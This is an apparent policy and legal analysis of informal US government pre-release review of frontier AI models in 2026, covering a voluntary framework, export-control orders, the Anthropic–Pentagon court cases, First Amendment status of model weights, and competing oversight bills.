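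None of these dates carries a penalty, but they make it possible to say when a company has broken its word. The British lawmakers who accused Google of breaking its Seoul pledge in 2025 had no missed deadline to point to. On 1 January 2027, journalists and members of Congress can ask each signatory whether it has an auditor, and one that doesn't will have missed a deadline and will probably feel obliged to give a reason. The other five will also have an interest in the answer, since they will have paid for their own auditors.

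The dates have less force than they could because they apply to setting up the controls and do little to ensure that the controls work well. A company can hire an auditor on time and then show it very little. AP notes that AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them altogether. The reported milestones do not require anyone to publish the auditor's name or findings. Officials set the first deadline only four weeks ahead, which suggests that they expected the companies to have done much of the work already. Many developers had internal safety teams long before the Accord.

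A second round of dates, for publishing audit results or fixing the problems auditors found, would test the companies more seriously, as would a public list of which companies had met the first round.

### The five markers in December 2026

Under the five markers set out at the start, pre-release review was a regular practice for two companies by December 2026, but the evidence does not show that it was a norm.

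Federal review was certainly repeated. OpenAI and Anthropic had gone through some form of federal testing or clearance for GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.1, and officials had reportedly claimed first access to Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The 28 messages about trusted partners suggest regular contact between companies and officials. An official also said that the policy applied to every new frontier model. There is no comparable public account for Google, Meta or xAI, all of which had reason to take part. Because there are so few frontier developers, evidence about even one more would help considerably in judging how widespread review was.

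Companies appear to have planned around review. They submitted customer lists for approval, and Altman briefed officials on a forthcoming model while the officials were still writing the rules. The framework encouraged this by asking for models that were nearly ready to launch. But no company has published a release schedule that sets aside time for the government, and the Astra release does not show how much of the delay, if any, came from the review.

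The evidence that companies felt an obligation is much weaker. Altman's "of course" is still the best statement of it, and it is ambiguous. The source who spoke of "good graces" was describing prudence. The Accord uses the language of commitment, but about internal controls and audits, so it is evidence for a different norm. Companies not included in the August briefing could not have accepted terms they had never seen. An apology from a developer for skipping a review, or its criticism of a competitor for skipping one, would be more informative than anything its executives have said so far.

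Nobody knows how officials would respond to a refusal under the framework, because no company is known to have refused. Officials have imposed only one severe penalty, Anthropic's 19-day shutdown in June, and Anthropic had cooperated. Companies probably expect serious consequences for refusing, and that expectation may be enough to make them comply. The Accord may provide a small test in January 2027, if a signatory misses a deadline and officials have to decide whether to say so.

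Federal testing continued after the change of president in 2025 and after CAISI lost two directors in 2026, and the review continued after David Sacks left his White House post. But the clearance of customers and the claim to test models before Britain does date only from the summer and autumn of 2026. Both run through the Office of the National Cyber Director under Cairncross, and neither has yet been through a change of administration. A new president could drop them without repealing anything, and because the framework is secret, the public might not find out for some time.

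## What courts can check when nothing was ordered

OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 for 13 days in summer 2026 because officials had asked it to, and no court examined whether they could lawfully do so. A challenger would have needed a government act that courts can review, an injury caused by that act, and a law or constitutional right it violated. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) describes the June executive order as resting on broad executive discretion and meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

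### What counts as a government act

Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets courts set aside final agency action. Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if the agency has finished making its decision and the decision has legal consequences. A request to delay a launch usually has none, because a company can refuse without breaking the law. Lost sales do not normally count as legal consequences.

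The Act also does not cover the president or White House aides who only advise and assist the president. Two White House offices made the request about GPT-5.6, so to challenge it, OpenAI might first have had to argue that those offices were agencies.

Courts can review a binding decision even when an official announces it informally. In *CropLife America v. EPA* (2003), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a press release because it firmly barred the agency from considering certain studies that tested pesticides on people. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, applies similar reasoning to a social media post. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted in February 2026 that military contractors could no longer do business with Anthropic, "effective immediately". Judge Rita Lin held that the post was final agency action.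 She noted that the Pentagon could enforce it by quietly denying future contracts to companies that disobeyed.

Courts might be able to review the voluntary framework on the same reasoning if its text commits officials to treating unreviewed models in a particular way. That argument is hard to make because the government will not release the text. English judges have a more flexible test. In *Datafin*, they held that they could review the Takeover Panel's decisions because of its role in public regulation.

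### Who can sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A developer that delays a launch loses sales, but it will seldom want to sue officials who may review its next model. If the developer agreed to wait, the government can also argue that the company caused its own loss.

Customers are freer to sue but have a weaker case, as *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows. Two states and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials, alleging that the White House, the FBI, health agencies and others had pressed platforms such as Facebook to suppress posts about Covid-19 and elections. Lower courts ordered officials to stop, but the Supreme Court reversed 6–3 without deciding whether the pressure had been lawful.

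The users wanted an order covering future conduct, so they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their posts because of pressure from a particular official. But the platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts and had started doing so before many of the contacts with officials. The Court also refused to let the users sue merely as people who wanted to read what others had posted. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought one of the users had shown enough and warned that officials would learn they could get away with subtle coercion.

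A business that could not get GPT-5.6 could prove the cause more easily than those users, because OpenAI said publicly that it had limited the release at the government's request. The cause would be harder to prove in other cases, such as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI paused work on that model to add its own safeguards, so a customer could not easily tell how much of the wait was due to officials. Even with that proof, a court order against the officials would not require OpenAI to release anything.

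An organisation that OpenAI proposed as an early user but officials turned down would probably have a better claim, since officials made a decision about it specifically. However, it might never learn of that decision, because the government keeps its messages about trusted partners secret.

### The export-control letter

In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a formal order that made it withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could clearly have shown an injury, but export law would have made a challenge difficult because it gives the government unusual freedom from ordinary procedure and court review.

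Commerce did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which it issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations list goods, software and technology that need a licence for some or all destinations. Commerce can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that certain exports now need a licence. Commerce had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The restriction takes effect at once, without public notice or comment, and competitors that have not received a letter can export as before.

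The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted plainly outside their statutory powers, but the second argument rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on a Commerce blacklist, arguing that the Act did not allow listings over human rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit said the company had to show a violation of a clear and specific statutory command, and it refused to suspend the listing. Under that standard, Anthropic would have had to do more than show that its reading of the law was more convincing than Commerce's.

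How well the regulations fit an AI model depends on what Commerce meant to control. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities.

- Model weights fit best, because they are a piece of technology that someone could send abroad. But customers of a hosted service never receive the weights, which stay on the company's servers. A control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees, including researchers who might be needed to fix the problem.
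- The model's answers could also qualify. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and the controlled items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that helped a foreigner build such software might therefore be an export. This would justify blocking all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, which was exactly what the company and the government disagreed about.
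- Access to the running model is the hardest to fit. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. Commerce itself advised in 2009 that a company selling remote computing power was not exporting anything to the user.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to foreign remote access. Rozenshtein says members thought the bill was necessary because existing law did not clearly cover such access. The bill supports Anthropic's side, but one chamber's vote in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

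Commerce's argument about dangerous answers is probably its best, since it does not require a court to treat every conversation with a chatbot as an export. Even so, Commerce would have had to defend a very broad order on disputed facts. Anthropic settled, so the question remains unresolved. Open-weight models raise another problem, because the regulations generally exclude software and technology that anyone can freely obtain.

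### Whether Congress must authorise a licence

If the government openly required a licence for every frontier model, companies would ask which statute allowed it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not rely on a rarely used part of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal. The court applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it makes a decision of vast economic and political significance.

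*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) further weakened agencies' position by ending a 40-year-old rule that judges accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best, though Congress can still clearly grant an agency discretion.

Mark and Scher conclude that a system of government approval for AI models would need new legislation. That seems right for a general licence, because no existing statute clearly provides for one. But their conclusion is less useful for challenging the practices of 2026, because the major questions doctrine limits powers that officials claim, and officials who only make a request aren't claiming any. Executive Order 14409 went further and said that its review provisions should not be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

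The doctrine may also be weaker in national security cases. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied it to national security or foreign policy. In February 2026 the Court held that a 1977 emergency-powers statute did not let the president impose tariffs, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine. *Loper Bright* is also limited, because it interpreted the Administrative Procedure Act, and the 2018 export law exempts Commerce from the relevant part of that Act.

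Together these rulings give officials a reason to avoid formal rules. A licensing regulation would invite a lawsuit that the government might well lose, but officials might get the same delay through a phone call with little legal risk.

### When a request is really a threat

Courts look more closely at informal pressure when it affects speech. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from obscene and otherwise unsuitable publications. The commission could not ban a book or punish a seller, but it sent a distributor at least 35 notices listing publications it considered objectionable. In the notices, the commission thanked the distributor in advance for its cooperation and mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. The distributor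 stopped selling the listed books and returned unsold copies.

The Supreme Court held that the commission's notices were unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor was formally free to ignore them. It observed that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The justices looked at what the commission did in practice and found that it suppressed books without a court first deciding whether they were obscene.

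*Bantam Books* also dealt with victims who would rather not sue. A distributor who lost a few titles had little financial reason to go to court, but the Court let four publishers bring the case because the commission had obviously intended to stop their books from circulating. Officials could still consult a distributor privately if they genuinely wanted to help it obey the law.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned pressure on companies that did business with a speaker, the gun-rights group NRA. Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates banks and insurers. The NRA alleged that she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and told them the agency would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped providing insurance to gun groups. She later published letters urging banks and insurers to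 consider the reputational risks of dealing with such groups. Lloyd's and others ended their arrangements with the NRA.

The Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Judges may consider the official's wording and tone, the official's regulatory power, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences, but no single factor decides the case. Vullo could criticise the NRA and enforce insurance law, but she could not use that enforcement to silence the group. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

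OpenAI could have made a fairly good case that the GPT-5.6 request was coercive. Commerce had just shut down a competitor's models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wanted every relevant part of the government to approve GPT-5.6. But *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* forbid coercion that aims to suppress speech, so OpenAI would also have had to persuade a court that officials were restricting speech when they delayed a model because of its hacking abilities.

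### Licences to speak and the status of model weights

If releasing a model is speech, compulsory review is a prior restraint, and a government that requires permission to speak must meet strict conditions. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed a civil rights leader's conviction for marching without a permit. The city could refuse permits on grounds as vague as public "welfare" or "convenience", and the Court held that permit laws must set narrow, objective and definite standards.

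*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) added procedural rules. A cinema owner had shown a film without first submitting it to the state censors. The state admitted that they would have approved it. The Court overturned his conviction because the system could delay a lawful film too long. Under the ruling, a censor must, within a short, fixed time, either approve a film or go to court and prove that the law does not protect it. A judge must then decide promptly.

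The voluntary framework would probably fail these tests if they applied. Its criteria are secret, the executive order sets no limit on how long a model may be restricted to trusted partners, and nobody has to take the matter to a judge. The government would answer that the framework is voluntary and that a model is not speech.

The best case for treating weights as speech starts with computer code. A Ninth Circuit panel concluded in *Bernstein* that source code could be speech, but the court later withdrew the opinion. Another federal appeals court reached the same conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is still good law in its region. Weights are also information, and in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) the Supreme Court struck down a limit on selling data about doctors' prescriptions. Developers train a model to write in certain ways and refuse certain requests, somewhat as an editor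 decides what a magazine will print. Researchers can also study published weights to learn how a model works.

On the other side, no person can read a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, and find an idea in them. They mainly make a machine work. For this reason, Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build models but not the weights. Even if weights are partly speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court held that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

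The argument against First Amendment protection is stronger for a hosted model, because the company keeps the weights private and sells a service. The company would have a better claim to protection for the text the model produces. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects what people write with a model's help, but courts have not settled this. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

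Mark and Scher expect a statutory approval system to survive even if the First Amendment applies, provided it has proper safeguards. Vagle (2026) similarly argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that, although it is unclear whether weights are speech, any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible because published standards and firm deadlines would be useful even if no court required them.

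### Anthropic and the Pentagon

One AI company, Anthropic, took a dispute about official pressure to court, though it concerned the use of a model rather than its release. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services. The threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Anthropic was both dangerous and essential.

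Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the boycott by military contractors. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes. One, known as section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, also covers the risk that any person may "otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. The case in California challenged the section 3252 designation and the wider bans, and the case in the D.C. Circuit challenged the designation under the 2018 Act.

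In California, Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements. The Pentagon's main justification was a four-page memorandum, written after both social media posts, in which an official complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days after writing it, the same official emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted, and that a company does not become a saboteur by openly insisting on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute authorised the contractor boycott. Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and said that the Pentagon remained free to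 choose another supplier.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 Act. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The result depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because section 3252 requires a hostile motive and the 2018 Act does not. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority also rejected the constitutional claims, finding that the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic's objections afterwards, and that it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term rather than for its advocacy.

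Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the Act covers only subversive or deceptive conduct. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

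The judges disagreed about motive on largely the same facts. The D.C. Circuit's view fits the ultimatum of 24 February, which was about contract terms and came before Amodei's statement. It also fits the Pentagon's willingness to keep working with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy on AI safety. Lin's view better explains Hegseth's complaints about the company's "rhetoric", as well as the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott, which went far beyond what a dissatisfied customer needs. Refusing to take part in something is not automatically speech, as Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues, but the officials' own words suggested they also disliked what the company was saying.

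Supporters of the Pentagon think that Lin underestimated the military's problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a policy institute allied with Trump, Thayer (2026) accepted that "a company may criticize the government and decline its business," but argued that a supplier creates too much uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Seventeen former national security officials disagreed in a brief to the D.C. Circuit in October, writing that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that "falls out of favor" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

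By December 2026 Anthropic had won one case and lost the other. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* reports that Lin's permanent injunction stands but that defence contractors must still treat the exclusion under the 2018 Act as active. That exclusion covers only the Pentagon's systems and contracts. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the request, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

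The litigation shows that a company can challenge official pressure once officials carry out a threat, and that officials' public remarks can become evidence against them. It does not settle when a quiet request is coercive, or whether releasing a model is speech. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude an American supplier for restrictions that the supplier imposed openly and in good faith. National Law Review warns that the same reasoning could cover a software company able to cut off a customer that does not pay. The ruling may even make quiet requests more effective, because officials do not need to mention this power to a developer with military business.

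### A telephone call

Suppose an official calls a developer a week before a launch and asks it to wait two weeks so government staff can run more tests. The official makes no threat. The developer agrees and then wonders whether it could have gone to court.

If the developer had sued over the call, it would probably have lost. The call changed no legal rights, so there was no final agency action. The official claimed no statutory power, so a court would have had no reason to consider the major questions doctrine. The two-week delay would also have ended before most judges could rule. Courts sometimes still hear short disputes that are likely to recur between the same parties, and a frontier developer could plausibly argue that this one would. Its customers would have trouble tracing their injury to the government, as the plaintiffs in *Murthy* did, especially if the developer also gave its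 own reasons for the delay.

That leaves a claim of coercion under *Vullo*. The polite wording and the silence about consequences favour the official, but the caller's job could matter more. A government tester has no power to punish the company, but a senior Commerce official might be able to arrange an export-control letter. A call from Commerce would also have sounded more threatening in late June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline, than a year earlier.

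The reason for the request could matter even more. If the official wanted time to test the model's hacking abilities, the developer would have to show that the delay was an attempt to suppress speech, which would be difficult. If the official wanted the delay because the model's answers criticised the president, the developer would have a much stronger claim, even if the official had used the same words.

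The developer could improve its position by asking the official to put the request in writing and name the legal authority for it. The official might then drop the request or confirm that the developer was free to launch. A written instruction not to launch would give a court something to review. If the developer refused and officials retaliated, it would have a clear injury, but its case might still not be easy to win. A private refusal may not count as protected speech, and if officials retaliated with an export-control letter, most of the ordinary grounds for review would be unavailable.

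## The dispute over writing AI model review into law

A court is unlikely to help much if a developer delays a launch because an official called. Firmer rules for pre-release review would have to come from the administration or Congress. In December 2026, people in Washington still disagreed about whether to have such rules.

### Keeping it informal for now

In *Agency Threats* (2011), Columbia law professor Tim Wu defended official warnings as an alternative to rules in fast-changing industries. Without warnings, he reasoned, an agency must either make a rule that will probably last for years, even though it knew little when it wrote it, or do nothing and have no say while the industry takes shape. A warning works at once, and officials can drop it when they learn more. Wu thought informality was much harder to justify in a settled industry.

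One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including customers' freedom to use the applications they wanted. The commission later investigated Madison River, a small telephone company, for allegedly blocking internet calls, and the company paid $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing. In *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, Brito (2014) objects that Powell had set this policy without rulemaking, and that courts later found the commission had no statutory authority for such rules. The commission did not adopt a formal rule until 2010.

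AI in 2026 fits Wu's description well. A rule written in March would probably have been out of date in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. But Wu was defending warnings that officials cannot enforce, so the argument supports the request to limit GPT-5.6 better than it supports the export-control letter to Anthropic, which threatened criminal penalties.

Uncertainty does not explain secrecy either. Powell made his demands in public. Officials who are unsure where to set a limit can publish a provisional one and revise it later, as NIH did with its gene-splicing guidelines, which it amended about every three months after 1978. Brito adds that an agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start a rulemaking and abandon it if no rule proves necessary.

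Informal positions can also be harder to change than Wu's argument implies. The Food and Drug Administration relied on informal warnings when medical devices began to include computers in the late 1980s, and its approach became outdated as the technology changed. Something similar could happen with AI. Officials improvised a process for approving GPT-5.6's early users in June 2026 and were still approving customers in September, although nobody had publicly argued for continuing.

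The Trump administration's argument is mostly about competition. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and has cited the risk that China will catch up. He has preferred promises such as the Accord, which leave companies to police themselves.

David Sacks, who by September chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave reasons why companies might do this well. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down if their unreleased models worried them, since they needed nobody's permission. He argued that they would face enormous lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punished companies whose models behaved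 unpredictably.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants companies to remain liable but does not think liability alone will keep AI safe. In a passage quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". He has welcomed the Accord but warns that a single company breaking its promises could endanger the public. Lawsuits also come after the damage, and a company might not be able to pay for a very large disaster.

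### No settled role for government

Sacks objects to any regular government role in model releases, whatever it is called. In August he attacked a proposal for an oversight body modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that he called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected models to wait in line for tests while China moved ahead, and noted that regulators take years to approve new drugs and aircraft.

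A queue of models awaiting review is a real concern. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed to a recent three-month period in which developers released six models. If each review had taken 90 days, the limit in the May draft of the executive order, officials would have had to run about six at once. At 30 days, the limit in the final order, they would have had to run about two. The length of the queue would depend heavily on the deadline and on how many testers the government hired.

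Frazier and Rozenshtein mainly reply that officials will ask for access whether or not a process exists. They wrote this in May, just after Trump cancelled the signing of the order. Within about three weeks, the Commerce Department had shut down Anthropic's models. They also expected large businesses to hesitate over new models if nobody could tell them how risky the models were. They thought lasting stability would have to come from Congress, because the president's policy depended too much on whom he had spoken to last.

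Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a voluntary system cannot bind a developer that is reckless, answers to a foreign adversary or changes its mind about cooperating. It accepts that tests for many risks are too poor to support compulsory review, but argues that tests for hacking are good enough because a model either exploits a given software flaw or does not. That is a fair case for compulsory testing of hacking abilities, though such tests show little about how a model would behave on its own.

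Sacks's other worry is harder to dismiss. After the November elections he predicted a federal department that would hold up each frontier model until the developer dealt with officials' concerns, including about "disinformation". Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) quotes him as expecting a "surveillance and censorship state". Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, has a similar fear about the Trump administration, which he thinks could secretly demand changes to a model's output before allowing its release. Neither man trusts the other side's officials with the power to delay models without published criteria, which is a good argument for publishing criteria whichever party is in office.

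### Publishing the process first

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, thinks reviewing frontier models for security is reasonable in principle. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) asks for a procedure that companies and the public can read, with the details of the tests kept secret. She cites export controls on encryption, under which officials published the key lengths that mattered without revealing how they assessed products.

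Her first demand is a public description of the abilities that bring a model under review, so that a developer can predict the answer before it finishes training. She also wants a fixed maximum period for review, after which the company may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. Each review would end in one of five results:

- release
- release with conditions
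- limited release
- a short delay to gather more evidence
- a restriction under a named law

Officials would give written reasons, and the developer could appeal to another part of the government.

De Mooy also wants the criteria for choosing early users to be published. About 100 organisations had access when she wrote in August, and nobody outside the process knew how officials had picked them. Under her proposal, the public would get yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed, how long the reviews took and what officials decided. If officials repeatedly failed to report, their authority would expire or go back to Congress for renewal.

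The executive order lets a model stay with trusted partners indefinitely, whereas De Mooy's default would force officials to justify keeping it there. If the threshold is published, a developer may design a model to fall just below it. De Mooy acknowledges this risk for thresholds based on computing power, which a developer can also get around with training that takes little computing power after the main run. She would use such a threshold only to decide which models to examine more closely.

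Publishing the criteria would still leave the administration free to change its mind. The Atlantic Council supports publication but notes that a president can undo executive measures as easily as make them. Even so, publication looks like the easiest improvement available, and it would give Congress a text to start from, as companies' published safety frameworks did for California.

### A statute with limits

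Conner wants Congress to decide what the president may do. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He would allow temporary restrictions, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule them. These protections would apply whatever legal authority officials used, so that officials who disliked the new procedure could not avoid them by going back to export controls.

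Under the Atlantic Council's more detailed proposal, CAISI would evaluate models, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau could restrict one only on a written CAISI finding. To suspend public access in an emergency, the government would need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, which it would send to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The time limit would not have shortened Fable 5's 19-day shutdown, but the government would have had to explain the shutdown in writing.

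The Council also sees a danger in linking tests to enforcement, because companies may stop volunteering information to CAISI if it can lead to a ban. The Council would therefore avoid making review depend on what companies choose to disclose. A duty to give testers access would also help, since a company could not avoid scrutiny by withholding information.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes regulating much more than model releases. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarises his five proposals. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's. Companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor.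 They would also have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

The voluntary framework mainly covers finished models and the people who might misuse them, so most of this would be new. Anthropic is trying some of it without a law. It plans to test a 14-day wait, far short of 60 days, before using a new model in research, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A company that waits alone loses time to its competitors, which is probably why Amodei wants a law that covers every company.

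### Capture and weak tests

Critics suspect a more selfish reason. In 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that Amodei's plan would burden new companies and perhaps open-weight developers, the main long-term competitors of Anthropic and OpenAI. It also disputes the independence of the outside evaluators. Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that since the printing press, fear of new technologies has repeatedly produced laws that protect established firms and discourage experiments.

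Anthropic's own draft bill gives the critics some support, though not on costs, because it would apply only to the largest developers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft covers companies with very large models and either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up would have no direct duties until it grew that large. But the draft would also override some state laws and make it hard for the government to block a model. It would bar every federal agency from suspending a model except the Commerce Department, which would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt it.

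Anthropic had an obvious interest in that clause after June. The clause may still be good policy, because it would replace an unexplained letter with evidence before a judge. Mowshowitz objected for the opposite reason to Sacks, arguing that the draft asked too little of companies in return for overriding state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said that the draft left out some of the company's newer ideas and that Anthropic would revise its language on state laws. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, which states could exceed in most areas.

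A statute could also lock in tests that achieve little. The leading developers already test their models and pay outsiders to test them too, and Mowshowitz doubts that requiring this would change much. He suspects that a company aiming only to meet the letter of the law could write an impressive risk report without running a safer laboratory. This objection is strong against a statute that requires only paperwork, but weaker against one that gives independent testers access and lets them report what they find.

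### Who gains from informality

The largest developers have had the most influence over the voluntary framework, since they commented on its draft. Stan reports that the groups seeking the text, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, say secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories. Informality seems to have given these companies an advantage over smaller competitors, but it has also hurt them, as the shutdown of Fable 5 and the delay to GPT-5.6 showed.

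A smaller developer is at a disadvantage even if officials never ask it for anything. It has to guess whether its next model will count as state-of-the-art, and it may have nobody in Washington who can find out. De Mooy expects small firms, researchers and civil society groups to lack the standing to negotiate over early access. Customers such as hospitals, universities and banks can lose a model they depend on without warning because of a government decision. An approved early user, by contrast, can repair its software or build products before its competitors see the model.

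Open-weight developers have probably gained the most freedom, since the framework exempts their models, although not all of them welcomed the exemption. A statute could remove it, for example by setting a threshold based on computing power, which would cover models that anyone can download as well as those that stay on a company's servers.

Foreign governments have mostly lost out. UK AISI reportedly lost early access to some new models at American request, and Britain had no legal right to object. Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, writes in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that countries outside the United States can build on American models that Washington might cut off, or on domestic and open models, many of them Chinese, that are less advanced and carry other risks. He thinks this could undermine the American aim of getting allies to rely on American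 technology. An American statute would help other countries only if it limited the use of export controls, and they would have no vote on it.

The officials who run the system gain discretion. Conner gives the example of an administration that secretly names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this has happened, but because the list of partners is secret, the public would have trouble finding out.

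### The bills before Congress

None of the main proposals had become law by early December 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the broadest, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), as a discussion draft. It includes sections on CAISI, disclosure and independent verification. In July they turned part of it into a bill, the Frontier Act (Washington Examiner, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill went to two House committees on the day they introduced it (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

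| Proposal | Status | Who would assess models or decide | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, 2 June 2026 | Independent auditors | Disclosure, audits and security testing |
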